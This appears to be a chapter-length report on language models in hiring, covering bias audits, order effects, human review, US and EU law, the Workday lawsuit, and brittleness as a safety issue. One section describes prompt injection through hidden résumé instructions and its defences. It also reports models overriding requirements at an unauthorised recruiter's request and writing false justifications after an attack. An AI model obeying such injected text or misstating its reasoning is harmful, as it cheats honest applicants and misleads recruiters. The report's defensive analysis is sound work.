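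The salary and interview results can both be true. A salary estimate is partly a prediction of what employers pay, so a model that has learned from its training data that women earn less may give them lower estimates while inviting them to interview slightly more often. An employer who used one model for both tasks could then favour women when choosing whom to interview and underpay them when setting salaries.

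Vohra and Ravikiran found a further problem with audits. When they gave five models the same résumé under four names and asked for a ranking, every model returned a tie every time. The same happened when only a hobby differed. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. These ties are therefore weak evidence of how a model would rank real applicants.

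So the researchers also mixed candidates of different quality and rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level. The models almost never described these lists as tests, and still showed no racial penalty. Any penalty in the hiring rankings was probably smaller than about a twentieth of a place in a list of four. This is good evidence for these models, but it rests on only 12 basic résumés and 40 names.

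Vohra and Ravikiran almost reported a bias that did not exist. In a subset of their data, rewording the instruction seemed to bias the models against Black candidates by 0.32 rating points. But the two groups had been attached to different résumés, and a proper comparison reduced the difference to 0.01.

### Instructions to ignore gender, and résumés without names

Hoffstedde and colleagues told five models in Japanese to disregard the candidate's name and gender, as an employer worried about bias might, but the advantage for women barely changed. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of that advantage.

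But GPT-4o refused to assess 42% of the nameless résumés, apparently because the marker that replaced the name set off its safety filter. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless ones and found that some models scored a résumé lower when it had a name, whatever race or gender the name suggested, while others scored it higher. An employer therefore has to remove names from every application or from none. Removing names also leaves proxies for gender, such as a women's college, in place.

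### Preferring the better candidate and treating equals as equal

A model that ignored names completely could still be a bad screener. One that picked at random would pass every audit described so far, on average. Castleman and colleagues therefore test two things at once. Let R(a) be the set of candidate a's qualifications that matter for the job. The screener should

choose a over b if R(a) contains everything in R(b) and more

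choose neither if R(a) = R(b)

The researchers call the first requirement criterion validity and the second discriminant validity. These are the two conditions for understanding a task, in the practical sense used earlier, applied to hiring.

Castleman and colleagues used 186 real job descriptions to create pairs of résumés in which one candidate was known to be better. They had language models write a résumé that met exactly the stated requirements, then remove one to three required qualifications or add one to three preferred ones. The table shows how often four models picked the better candidate. The lower figure in each range is for résumés written by Claude Sonnet 4, and the higher figure is for those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

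| Differing qualifications | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.87–0.93 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.50–0.59 | 0.44–0.50 |
| Two | 0.97–0.99 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.74–0.90 | 0.66–0.77 |
| Three | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.86–0.97 | 0.76–0.88 |

Llama 3.3 70B did no better than a coin toss when candidates differed in one qualification, but it rarely chose the less qualified candidate. In 94% of its errors, it declined to choose, which the models were allowed to do. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was worse in practice because it chose the less qualified candidate in 65% of its errors.

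When the researchers used real, anonymised résumés from a Reddit forum, the share of correct choices for software engineering jobs fell by 0.09 on average, and for GPT-5 from 0.94 to 0.87. The share of pairs in which the models wrongly declined to choose rose by 0.10, which accounts for the whole drop. GPT-5 declined in the remaining 13% of pairs, so it almost never preferred the weaker candidate. Wrongly declining to choose is a tolerable fault if a person then reviews the case, but a serious one if the software treats "no preference" as a rejection.

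Some models found it harder to recognise when candidates were equally qualified. For software engineering jobs, GPT-5 correctly declined to choose between such candidates in 98% of pairs, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 18%. When models did choose, they sometimes invented a reason, such as better formatting when both résumés were formatted the same way. When forced to choose, the models selected white men least often overall, although GPT-5 showed hardly any difference between groups.

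These tests use unusually clear cases, in which one applicant has all of a rival's qualifications plus one more. Real applicants seldom compare so neatly. Usually one has more experience and the other a better degree, and no formula gives the right answer. Castleman and colleagues therefore treat a good result as necessary but not sufficient. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. Larger and newer models generally did better, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

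### The form of the question

The kind of verdict an employer asks for can matter as much as which model it uses. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) used a similar method to build 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and gave them to four recent models with freely available weights. They asked for a shortlisting decision, a score out of 100 and several other kinds of verdict. The table shows in how many of the 14 jobs a candidate did worse when the résumé lacked three required qualifications.

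| Model | Shortlisted less often | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 14 |

The loss nearly always lowered the models' scores, but it often left their decisions unchanged. For one software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, yet it shortlisted the candidate every time. Asking for a yes or a no leaves the threshold to the model, and the score that best separated a model's yeses from its noes ranged from 53 to 73 across models. An employer who asks for scores can set the threshold itself, but has to do so again for each model.

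The résumés with missing qualifications were not always obviously worse. People with experience in the relevant fields agreed with the intended order in about 80% of their judgements, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be reasonable.

In direct comparisons of two résumés, all four models picked the stronger one significantly more often when it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. With four candidates, the strongest did best when listed last.

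Vohra and Ravikiran found the opposite. Their models gave a small advantage, about a tenth of a place, to the candidate listed first. The two studies used different models and instructions, and neither explains the direction of the effect, so an employer cannot correct for order with a fixed adjustment. It can instead ask the model about each pair in both orders and treat the result as a tie if the winner changes, which doubles the number of queries. Trying every order soon becomes impractical for longer lists, since even four candidates can appear in 24 orders.

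An order effect may harm particular ethnic groups. If the software lists applicants alphabetically, people whose surnames begin with certain letters always get the worse position, and the first letters of surnames are distributed differently across ethnic groups. An audit that shuffles the candidates would not detect this.

Roy and colleagues report little or no bias connected with names, and found no significant effect of surnames associated with India's disadvantaged castes. That summary fits three of the models they tested but describes the fourth, Nemotron-3-Ultra, poorly. In a test with American names, Nemotron showed 29 significant differences between groups, while the other three models showed none. Nemotron gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

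### Instructions placed in a résumé

Unlike a program that counts words, a language model can follow written instructions. It receives the employer's instructions and the candidate's résumé as one text, so a candidate can try to instruct the model directly by including a passage that a human reader would ignore. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is a form of evasion, like the disguises that defeat hate-speech filters.

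Roy and colleagues placed such passages at the top, middle or end of résumés. They report that models followed the instructions in them in up to about 96% of cases without protection and in fewer than 6% with effective protection. For protection, the employer's software tells the model to treat everything in the résumé as information about the candidate, never as a command. The software can also mark where the résumé begins and ends or put a special symbol between all its words.

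No single version of the protection worked for every model. The warning alone was enough for GPT-OSS-120B. With both the warning and the symbols, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro obeyed far less often, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept obeying. The researchers also chose their attacks in advance, so an attacker who can try again after each failure may succeed more often.

Recruiters can misuse the system too. Without rules about who may change the criteria, the models complied 65% of the time when an unauthorised user asked them to waive a requirement and shortlist someone. Telling the models which permissions each user had, and marking the user's text, cut this to about 1%. Refusing every such request would also block exceptions that a manager is entitled to make. With both protections in place, three of the four models always followed authorised requests.

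In all 93 cases where an attack reversed the model's decision, the model's stated reasons also contained a new error or contradiction, such as listing a missing qualification as present. This happened in only eight of the 2,098 cases where the decision did not change. A recruiter who checks only the model's summary could read a tidy justification for a decision that the candidate's attack produced.

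### Whether a human reviewer catches the error

Many employers rely on a person to make the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard with 528 people recruited online. For each job, participants saw five candidates and had four minutes to choose three for an interview. Four were qualified, of whom two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified. A simulated AI, whose bias the researchers controlled, recommended candidates.

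Since participants chose three people, those who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

| Share of AI recommendations favouring white candidates | Chance that a participant favoured white candidates |
|---|---|
| No recommendations shown | 49% |
| 0% | 9% |
| 26% | 25% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 74% | 75% |
| 100% | 90% |

People's choices matched a moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly, in either direction, and people resisted an extreme bias only a little. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them in some conditions. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand seemed to make people about 13% more likely to choose against the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

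The experiment may somewhat understate how well human review works. The four qualified candidates were equally good by design, so participants never had to reject a better candidate to follow the AI. They were not professional recruiters, and nobody held them responsible for the outcome. On the other hand, the researchers discarded the 15% of trials in which someone picked the unqualified candidate, so the figures describe people who were paying attention. The simulated bias was also far larger than the gaps of one to three points that Gao and colleagues measured.

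More diligent reviewers would not solve the problem, because this kind of bias cannot be seen in a single case. Each recommendation in the experiment was defensible by itself, but the pattern across many jobs was not. A person can notice that a résumé lacks a required licence or contains a passage addressed to software, but somebody has to count a model's recommendations over hundreds of applications to notice that it slightly prefers one group.

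### Old faults and new ones

Amazon's hiring tool became notorious for its bias against women. The newest language models show less of this bias, and many earlier ones favor women instead, at least when choosing whom to interview. Salary estimates are an exception, though that evidence comes mostly from older models. Strong models also seldom prefer a clearly weaker candidate, whereas Amazon's tool made almost random recommendations.

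Employers can now ask a language model to compare several résumés at once, so its sensitivity to the order of candidates matters more. A model can also follow instructions written in a résumé, which is a new problem. Both kinds of brittleness depend heavily on how the employer sets up the software, so a test of the model alone will miss them.

A small remaining bias could matter more than its size suggests. Kline and colleagues found that human employers differ in how much they discriminate, so an applicant whom one company treats unfairly may do better at the next. If many companies use the same model with similar instructions, the applicant faces the same bias at each one.

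## When a biased screening result is unlawful discrimination

An audit can show that a screening model favours one group of candidates, but this does not prove that anyone has broken the law. In the United States, whether the bias is unlawful depends first on which of two kinds of discrimination a candidate alleges.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age. The candidate has to prove intent. Programming hiring software to reject women would be a clear example.

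Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Plaintiffs rely on statistics and don't have to prove intent, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The US Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in 1971, in a case about a power company that required a high-school diploma for jobs that people without one were already doing well. The requirement excluded far more Black applicants than white ones.

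A tool can be unlawful even if nobody meant it to be unfair. Nothing suggests that Amazon's engineers wanted their résumé scorer to mark down women. If recruiters had rejected people because of its scores, a claim of disparate treatment would probably have failed, but a claim of disparate impact might have succeeded.

*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit against the software company Workday, lists what the person suing has to show: a significant disparity affecting a protected group, the specific practice at issue, and a causal link between them. The employer can then defend the practice, as a hospital easily could if it required a nursing degree for nursing jobs. In race or sex cases, the employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business,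 and it can still lose if it refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have worked as well. In age cases, it only has to show that the practice was based on a reasonable factor other than age.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known test for a disparity comes from guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978. It divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the group that does best:

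ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate

A ratio of selection rates below four-fifths, or 0.80, generally counts as evidence of a disparity. Suppose an employer interviews 60% of the men who apply. If it interviews 48% of the women, the ratio is 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80, and the employer just passes. If it interviews 42% of the women, the ratio is 0.70, and it fails.

A practice can pass the four-fifths rule and still be unlawful. If a tool selects 60% of 500 men and 48% of 500 women, it passes, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 5,000 times if the tool treated both groups alike. Under the guidelines, a disparity within the rule's limit can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant. Failing the rule also proves little when there are few applicants. If an employer interviews six of ten men and four of ten women, the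 ratio is 0.67, which fails, but a gap like that often arises by chance in such small groups.

The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnicity but not age or disability, so the rule does not formally apply to the age claim against Workday.

### What the ratio cannot show

A tool that picks candidates at random will have a ratio close to 1. A tool that picks the best men and a random selection of women will too, as long as it picks the same share of each. The second tool is unfair to the best-qualified women, but comparing selection rates can't reveal this. The guidelines require evidence that a selection method is related to the job only once the method has produced a disparity.

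The ratio can also hide a tool's complete failure on a small group. Suppose the 500 women in the example include ten who are deaf, and the tool rejects all ten because it cannot transcribe their speech. The employer still interviews 240 women, or 48%, and passes. A separate ratio for deaf applicants would be zero, but the employer has to know who is deaf to calculate it. The ratio is also unstable when a group has only a few people. If five people from a group apply, interviewing three instead of two raises their rate from 40% to 60%, and the ratio from 0.67 to 1.

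Disability law partly avoids this problem. The Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits unjustified selection criteria that screen out an individual with a disability, and it requires reasonable accommodation. The deaf employee who complained about Intuit and HireVue therefore does not need a large group of rejected deaf applicants to have a case.

Hiring usually has several stages, and small disparities can compound. If women's selection rate is 85% of men's at the résumé stage and again at the interview stage, each stage passes, but the combined ratio is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. The gaps of one to three percentage points that researchers found in language models could also pass easily, since an employer that interviews 30% of one group and 28% of another has a ratio of 0.93.

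Some brittle behaviour is outside discrimination law. A personality score that changes with a résumé's file format has no disparate impact if the changes affect every group alike, even when many good candidates lose out.

### The claims against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform from 2017 onwards and that every employer rejected him.

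*Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), an order by federal judge Rita Lin, describes some of Mobley's job applications. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Another job allegedly had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing for that company. His résumé says that he graduated from Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college, in 1995. Any program that can use proxies could infer his likely race, sex and approximate age from that line.

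Judge Lin found it plausible that Workday's software had rejected Mobley for something other than his qualifications. She relied on the number and timing of the rejections and on his allegation that the software had learned from biased data, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, so the case continued on disparate impact alone.

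A hundred rejections are weaker evidence of discrimination than they seem. If each application has a 95% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that 100 in a row fail is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. If each has a 98% chance of failing, it is 13%. Workday says employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period at issue, so many people must have had long runs of bad luck. A rejection sent in the middle of the night suggests that the process was automated, but the computer may have been applying a simple rule that the employer chose. Mobley's claim only had to be plausible at this stage, but at trial he would have to compare older applicants with younger ones.

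### Can the software company be liable?

Workday argued that it only supplies software and that anti-discrimination law applies to employers. Mobley's lawyers gave several replies, two of which mattered most.

They argued that Workday was an employment agency. Lin rejected this because an employment agency finds workers for employers, and Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday did so. They also argued that Workday was its customers' agent. US law counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and Lin accepted that Workday could be an agent if its customers had given it a traditional hiring task, such as deciding whom to reject.

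She illustrated the need for this rule with an imaginary software company that secretly screens out every applicant who attended a historically Black college. The employers who use the software do not know this, so they do not intend to discriminate. If the software company were not liable either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Under the agent theory, a software maker isn't liable merely because an employer uses its product to discriminate. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision. Workday's liability therefore depends on how much its software decides. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The effect of that rating depends on whether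 an employer ignores it or, for example, interviews only people rated "strong".

### The certification of May 2025

On 16 May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a nationwide collective action, a lawsuit that people in a similar position can choose to join. It covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". An applicant belongs to this group if

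- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application,
- the result was not a recommendation to hire, and
- the employer received that result, or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

Workday objected that employers use different features and that applicants have different qualifications. Lin answered that everyone in the group had allegedly faced the same system, so they could try to prove its effect together. The effect may differ between employers as long as there is a disparity overall.

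The ruling is little evidence of whether the claim is true, because a court at this stage requires little more than plausible allegations. Its only direct consequence is that other applicants receive notice of the lawsuit. Workday fairly described it as a procedural ruling that "relies on allegations, not evidence", as quoted by Katsha (2026) in *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed In Lawsuit*.

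In July 2025, Lin extended the collective to people screened using features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought. More than 15,000 people have joined.

### The rulings of 2026

In March 2026, Lin held that job applicants, not only existing employees, can bring disparate-impact claims about age, HR Dive (2026) reported. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, so a higher court could still end this part of the case. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, because an appeal would not end the lawsuit sooner (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026).

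On 22 June Lin allowed claims under California's employment law to go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday allegedly designs and runs the software from its California headquarters, so the state's law can apply even when the applicant lives elsewhere. Lin also let one applicant argue that the software uses proxies for illness, such as medical leave. But she rejected a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was liable for how it hired its own staff, because the applicants did not have permission to add them.

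Other rulings made the case harder to prove. The applicants asked for employers' data on candidates, but the court refused to make Workday produce it. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, reports that the data sits in password-protected customer accounts that Workday may not freely access. The court also let Workday keep its bias tests of Candidate Skills Match confidential, because Workday's lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to give legal advice.

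### Workday's defence

Workday denies the allegations. It told HR Dive that its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". This answers a claim of intentional discrimination better than a claim of disparate impact, because a graduation year can serve as a proxy for age. Lin suggested using graduation years to identify applicants over 40 who should receive notice of the lawsuit. But this does not show that Workday's software used a proxy.

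On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the applicants' request for nationwide class actions covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of the 15,000 people who joined. It adds that two companies built the three disputed features with different data, and that employers decide whether to switch them on.

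It also says that the applicants' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. This is a serious gap in a case that depends on statistics, although the expert had no data on age to analyse. Outsiders have even less evidence because Workday's own tests are confidential.

Workday also argues that the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is less convincing because most job applications fail anyway. If a feature raised an older applicant's chance of rejection from 95% to 97%, that person would hardly notice, although the chance of success would have fallen from 5% to 3%, a ratio of 0.60.

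Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates.

### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. The EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing its own guidance on hiring algorithms, but later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

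The order changed what federal agencies enforce, but it did not repeal the statutes. Private lawsuits remain possible, and Lin certified the age collective three weeks after the order. But lawsuits are expensive, and the Workday case shows how hard it can be for applicants to get the data they need. A federal agency with the power to demand records from employers could get that data more easily.

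### State and city laws

New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer using such a tool must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year and must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates ratios like those in the four-fifths rule for sex, race and combinations of the two, but not for age or disability. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

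Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but few employers seem to have published audits. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues reported finding audits from only 18 of the 391 employers they checked. Some of the others may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that the law did not cover theirs because people made the final decision. In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible ones.

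California's rules, in force since October 2025, confirm that the state's discrimination law covers automated hiring systems and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. The rules do not require bias testing, but a court can consider whether an employer did any and how good it was. Strydom warns that employers cannot count on a software company's tests as evidence, since the company may keep them confidential.

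Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even if they didn't intend it. Employers may not use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group, and they must tell people when they use AI in hiring decisions. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

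Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, requires employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems and to assess those systems regularly. In March 2026, HR Dive reported that the law was due to take effect at the end of June. Colorado had already postponed it once, so employers should check the current text and date.

### The EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates count as high-risk. Companies that develop them must manage risks, use suitably representative data, examine that data for bias and make human oversight possible. Employers must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and tell candidates about its use.

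The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems, so the date that applies depends on the amended text. A separate ban on most systems that infer people's emotions at work has applied since February 2025.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust. They must handle errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings as well as possible, and developers must guard against inputs designed to cause mistakes, such as a résumé with hidden instructions. The US laws described here have no comparable requirement for hiring tools.

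| Law | Comparison of group results | Test on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| US disparate-impact law | Usually needed to prove a claim | Not required |
| New York City | Required every year | Not required |
| California | Not required, but can help a defence | Not required |
| Illinois | No particular test required | Not required |
| Colorado, as passed in 2024 | Assessment required, but no set formula | No particular test required |
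| EU AI Act | Check of data for bias required, but no set ratio | Robustness required, but no particular test |

Even the EU's Act leaves much to the developer. It does not require tests with deaf speakers, unusual file formats or foreign qualifications, and leaves such details largely to technical standards. A New York audit could include all such applicants and still miss a failure that affects them, because it reports only averages by sex and race.

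## Is brittleness a safety problem or a performance problem?

If a hiring tool passes its bias audit but rejects every deaf applicant, some people would call this a flaw to fix in the next version of an otherwise good product. Others would call the product unsafe, which implies that employers should not rely on it until it is fixed.

### Reliability and safety

Performance is how often a system is right, and safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. Engineers make a similar distinction between reliability and safety. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson of MIT defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, and an accident as an event involving an "unplanned and unacceptable loss". The engineering association IEEE sets a less absolute standard, under which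 a system is safe if its risks are acceptably low.

Leveson's example of a reliable but unsafe system is a chemical plant that steadily makes its product while releasing toxic material. A railway signal that turns red whenever its wiring breaks is safe even if it is unreliable, because its failures delay trains rather than cause collisions. Leveson calls such designs fail-safe.

Improving safety can worsen performance, and vice versa. A hiring tool that passes every doubtful application to a recruiter does less of the work its owner bought it for, but rejects fewer people by mistake.

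Engineers can measure reliability only against stated requirements and conditions, and trained classifiers often lack these. Amodei, Olah and colleagues point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that most machine-learning systems are sure to work well only if the inputs in use follow the same distribution as the training data. That condition is hard to check and rarely holds.

Leveson counts major financial losses as accidents, along with deaths and injuries. By that standard, long unemployment caused by faulty software could count as an accident, but wrongly removing a comment for an hour would not.

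### The argument in five premises

The case for treating brittleness as a safety problem rests on five premises:

1. Average accuracy does not limit the worst harm.
2. Failures cluster on particular people.
3. Copies of one model fail together.
4. Adversaries can search for the failures.
5. The system gives no warning, and the person harmed often cannot see the error.

If these claims are true of a system, a high accuracy score does not show that it is safe. Some of the claims have much better support than others, and none holds for every system.

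### What an average allows

Let p(x) be the share of cases in which input x occurs, e(x) the chance that the system gets it wrong, and h(x) the harm that this mistake does. Then

error rate = Σ p(x) e(x)

expected harm = Σ p(x) e(x) h(x)

Accuracy is one minus the error rate, so it does not depend on how much harm each error does. Suppose two systems each make a million decisions. The first makes 10,000 mistakes, and each wastes a minute of somebody's time, about a week in total. The second is more accurate, with only 1,000 mistakes, but it does more harm because ten of those mistakes each led to someone losing a job.

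Accuracy matters for safety because it limits the number of mistakes that could do harm. If every mistake does about the same harm, expected harm rises and falls with the error rate. The worst a song recommender can do is play a bad song, so its average accuracy is nearly all that its users need to know. Average accuracy is a poorer measure of harm for systems whose mistakes vary greatly in severity, such as a car's object detector.

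### Who bears the failures

If speech software gets 1% of requests wrong and the mistakes are spread evenly across users, someone who makes 100 requests a year will get one wrong result. If the same mistakes all fall on one user in a hundred, that person cannot use the software at all.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found a similar concentration in real hiring data. The company pymetrics asked job applicants to play online games that measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. It then trained classifiers to recommend applicants who played like an employer's current staff. The researchers obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, covering December 2018 to December 2022.

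Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But when the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of the positions with enough data failed the rule for Black applicants by more than chance would explain. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

The result shows how an acceptable average can hide positions where one group does badly. However, a lower selection rate does not prove that a classifier misjudged anyone, and about 60% of the applicants had not stated their race.

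Brittle systems fail the same people repeatedly when the cause of the failure stays with the person, as an accent or a native language does. Some brittle behaviour is not concentrated on particular people in this way, such as when Crystal's personality scores changed with the file format of a résumé.

### Ten employers and one model

Suppose a qualified candidate applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of qualified people. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the candidate is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and give it the same information, they all make the same mistakes, and the chance is 20%.

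Real employers probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Imagine that one candidate in ten has an unusual résumé, which each employer's software wrongly rejects 90% of the time. The software wrongly rejects everyone else 12.2% of the time, so the overall rate is still 20%. The chance that a candidate receives ten wrong rejections is then

0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9 × 0.122¹⁰ = 3.5%

| Employers' mistakes | Average wrong rejections per candidate | Candidates wrongly rejected by all ten |
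|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 1 in 10 million |
| Partly shared | 2 | 3.5% |
| Fully shared | 2 | 20% |

The software of every employer in the table is equally accurate, so testing one employer's software could not distinguish the three situations. Even a partial overlap makes complete exclusion hundreds of thousands of times more likely.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure such overlap by comparing how often all k systems fail the same person with how often they would do so by chance:

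H = P(all k systems fail the same person) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k)

where each f is the failure rate of one system. Independent failures give a value of 1, and the fully shared model in the example gives about two million. The researchers tested whether sharing parts of a system raises H. On three datasets commonly used in fairness research, sharing training data reliably did. Building several systems on the same pretrained model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it. Training only a simple final layer produced more overlap than adjusting the whole model.

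Those experiments used datasets with known correct answers, so the failures were real mistakes. The pymetrics records are closer to real life but don't show which rejections were mistakes. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. Pymetrics turned down 41.8% of applications on average, so if its decisions had been independent, about 3% (0.418⁴) would have received none. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, compared with about 0.02% if the decisions had been independent.

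This is partly because pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could count against an applicant at several employers. In 142 pairs of employers, both also used the same model for at least one position.

The researchers also had 939 applicants scored by 495 of the company's models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, but people apply for a limited range of jobs. When the researchers simulated applications to related positions, an applicant needed to apply to 25 of them to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

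For comparison, they analysed the fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to large companies, and found no more complete rejections than chance would produce. They suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be distinctive to centralised screening. But Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally attractive, which gave employers little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, so careful recruiters working independently would also reject some of the same people. The pymetrics data show that rejections were shared, but not how many were wrong.

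Hiring tools from different suppliers may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models often agree even when they are wrong, and warns that hiring software could systematically screen out the same applicants.

### Why shared mistakes are worse than scattered ones

A sceptic could ask why it matters whether ten people lose one job each or one person loses ten. Creel and Hellman (2022) give the most developed answer in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. They first concede that a single arbitrary rejection usually wrongs nobody, which many critics of hiring software would refuse to accept. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but applicants have no general right to be assessed sensibly. Exceptions include rejections that break a promise or rely on criteria that conceal discrimination.

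Creel and Hellman judge an arbitrary rule differently when it governs much of the job market. Suppose the few graduates of Williams College in a training set happened to be poor employees, and a model learned to reject everyone who studied there. The graduates can apply elsewhere if only one company uses this model, but if most companies do, they lose access to jobs, which they need to live a decent and independent life. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale requires a justification. An accidental pattern in the data doesn't provide one, and even the fact that a rule helps employers might not be enough.

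Shortcuts are more serious than their effect on accuracy suggests, because models from competing companies can learn the same shortcut if they train on the same data. Creel and Hellman mention that classifiers trained on the popular ImageNet collection confidently labelled an image of a squirrel leaning on a wet stone as a sea lion.

How much of this applies to hiring today depends on how concentrated the market is, and the available figures are poor. Bommasani and colleagues cite a report that over 60% of the Fortune 100 used HireVue's algorithms in 2023. But HireVue said in 2021 that most of its customers did not use its AI-based assessments, so its software may score far fewer applicants than its number of clients suggests.

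### Attackers and silent mistakes

An attacker can turn a rare failure into a frequent one, as people did when they disguised insults to get past hate-speech filters. If many sites use the same filter, a disguise that works on one works on all of them. This risk arises only where somebody gains from a failure. Spammers and abusive commenters do, and so do job applicants who hide instructions in their résumés, at the expense of honest competitors. But few people have a reason to make speech software misunderstand a deaf applicant.

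Mistakes that go unnoticed are a more general problem. Amodei and colleagues describe speech recognisers trained on clear recordings that perform very poorly on noisy ones, often while being highly confident in their wrong answers. They warn that a doctor may never be asked to check a wrong diagnosis if the system is confident in it, and that a safety check that itself relies on a trained model can fail without anyone noticing.

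Employers also get lopsided feedback. An employer finds out within months if a screener recommends a bad candidate, but if the screener rejects a good one, the employer never sees that person work and so doesn't learn of the mistake. The candidate usually gets a standard email with no explanation. Creel and Hellman give the example of a lender that explains it refused a loan because of an earlier bankruptcy. An applicant who never went bankrupt can then correct the record, but without the explanation she would not know it was wrong.

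Other victims notice the mistake at once, as the teenager in the Baltimore County gun alert did, but noticing helps only if there is still time to act.

The five premises therefore show that accuracy is not enough evidence of safety when a mistake can do serious harm and is hard to notice or reverse. This does not make brittleness a safety problem in every system. A brittle song recommender has only a performance problem, but a brittle résumé screener also has a safety problem when employers let it reject people without anyone reading their applications, especially if many employers use the same one.

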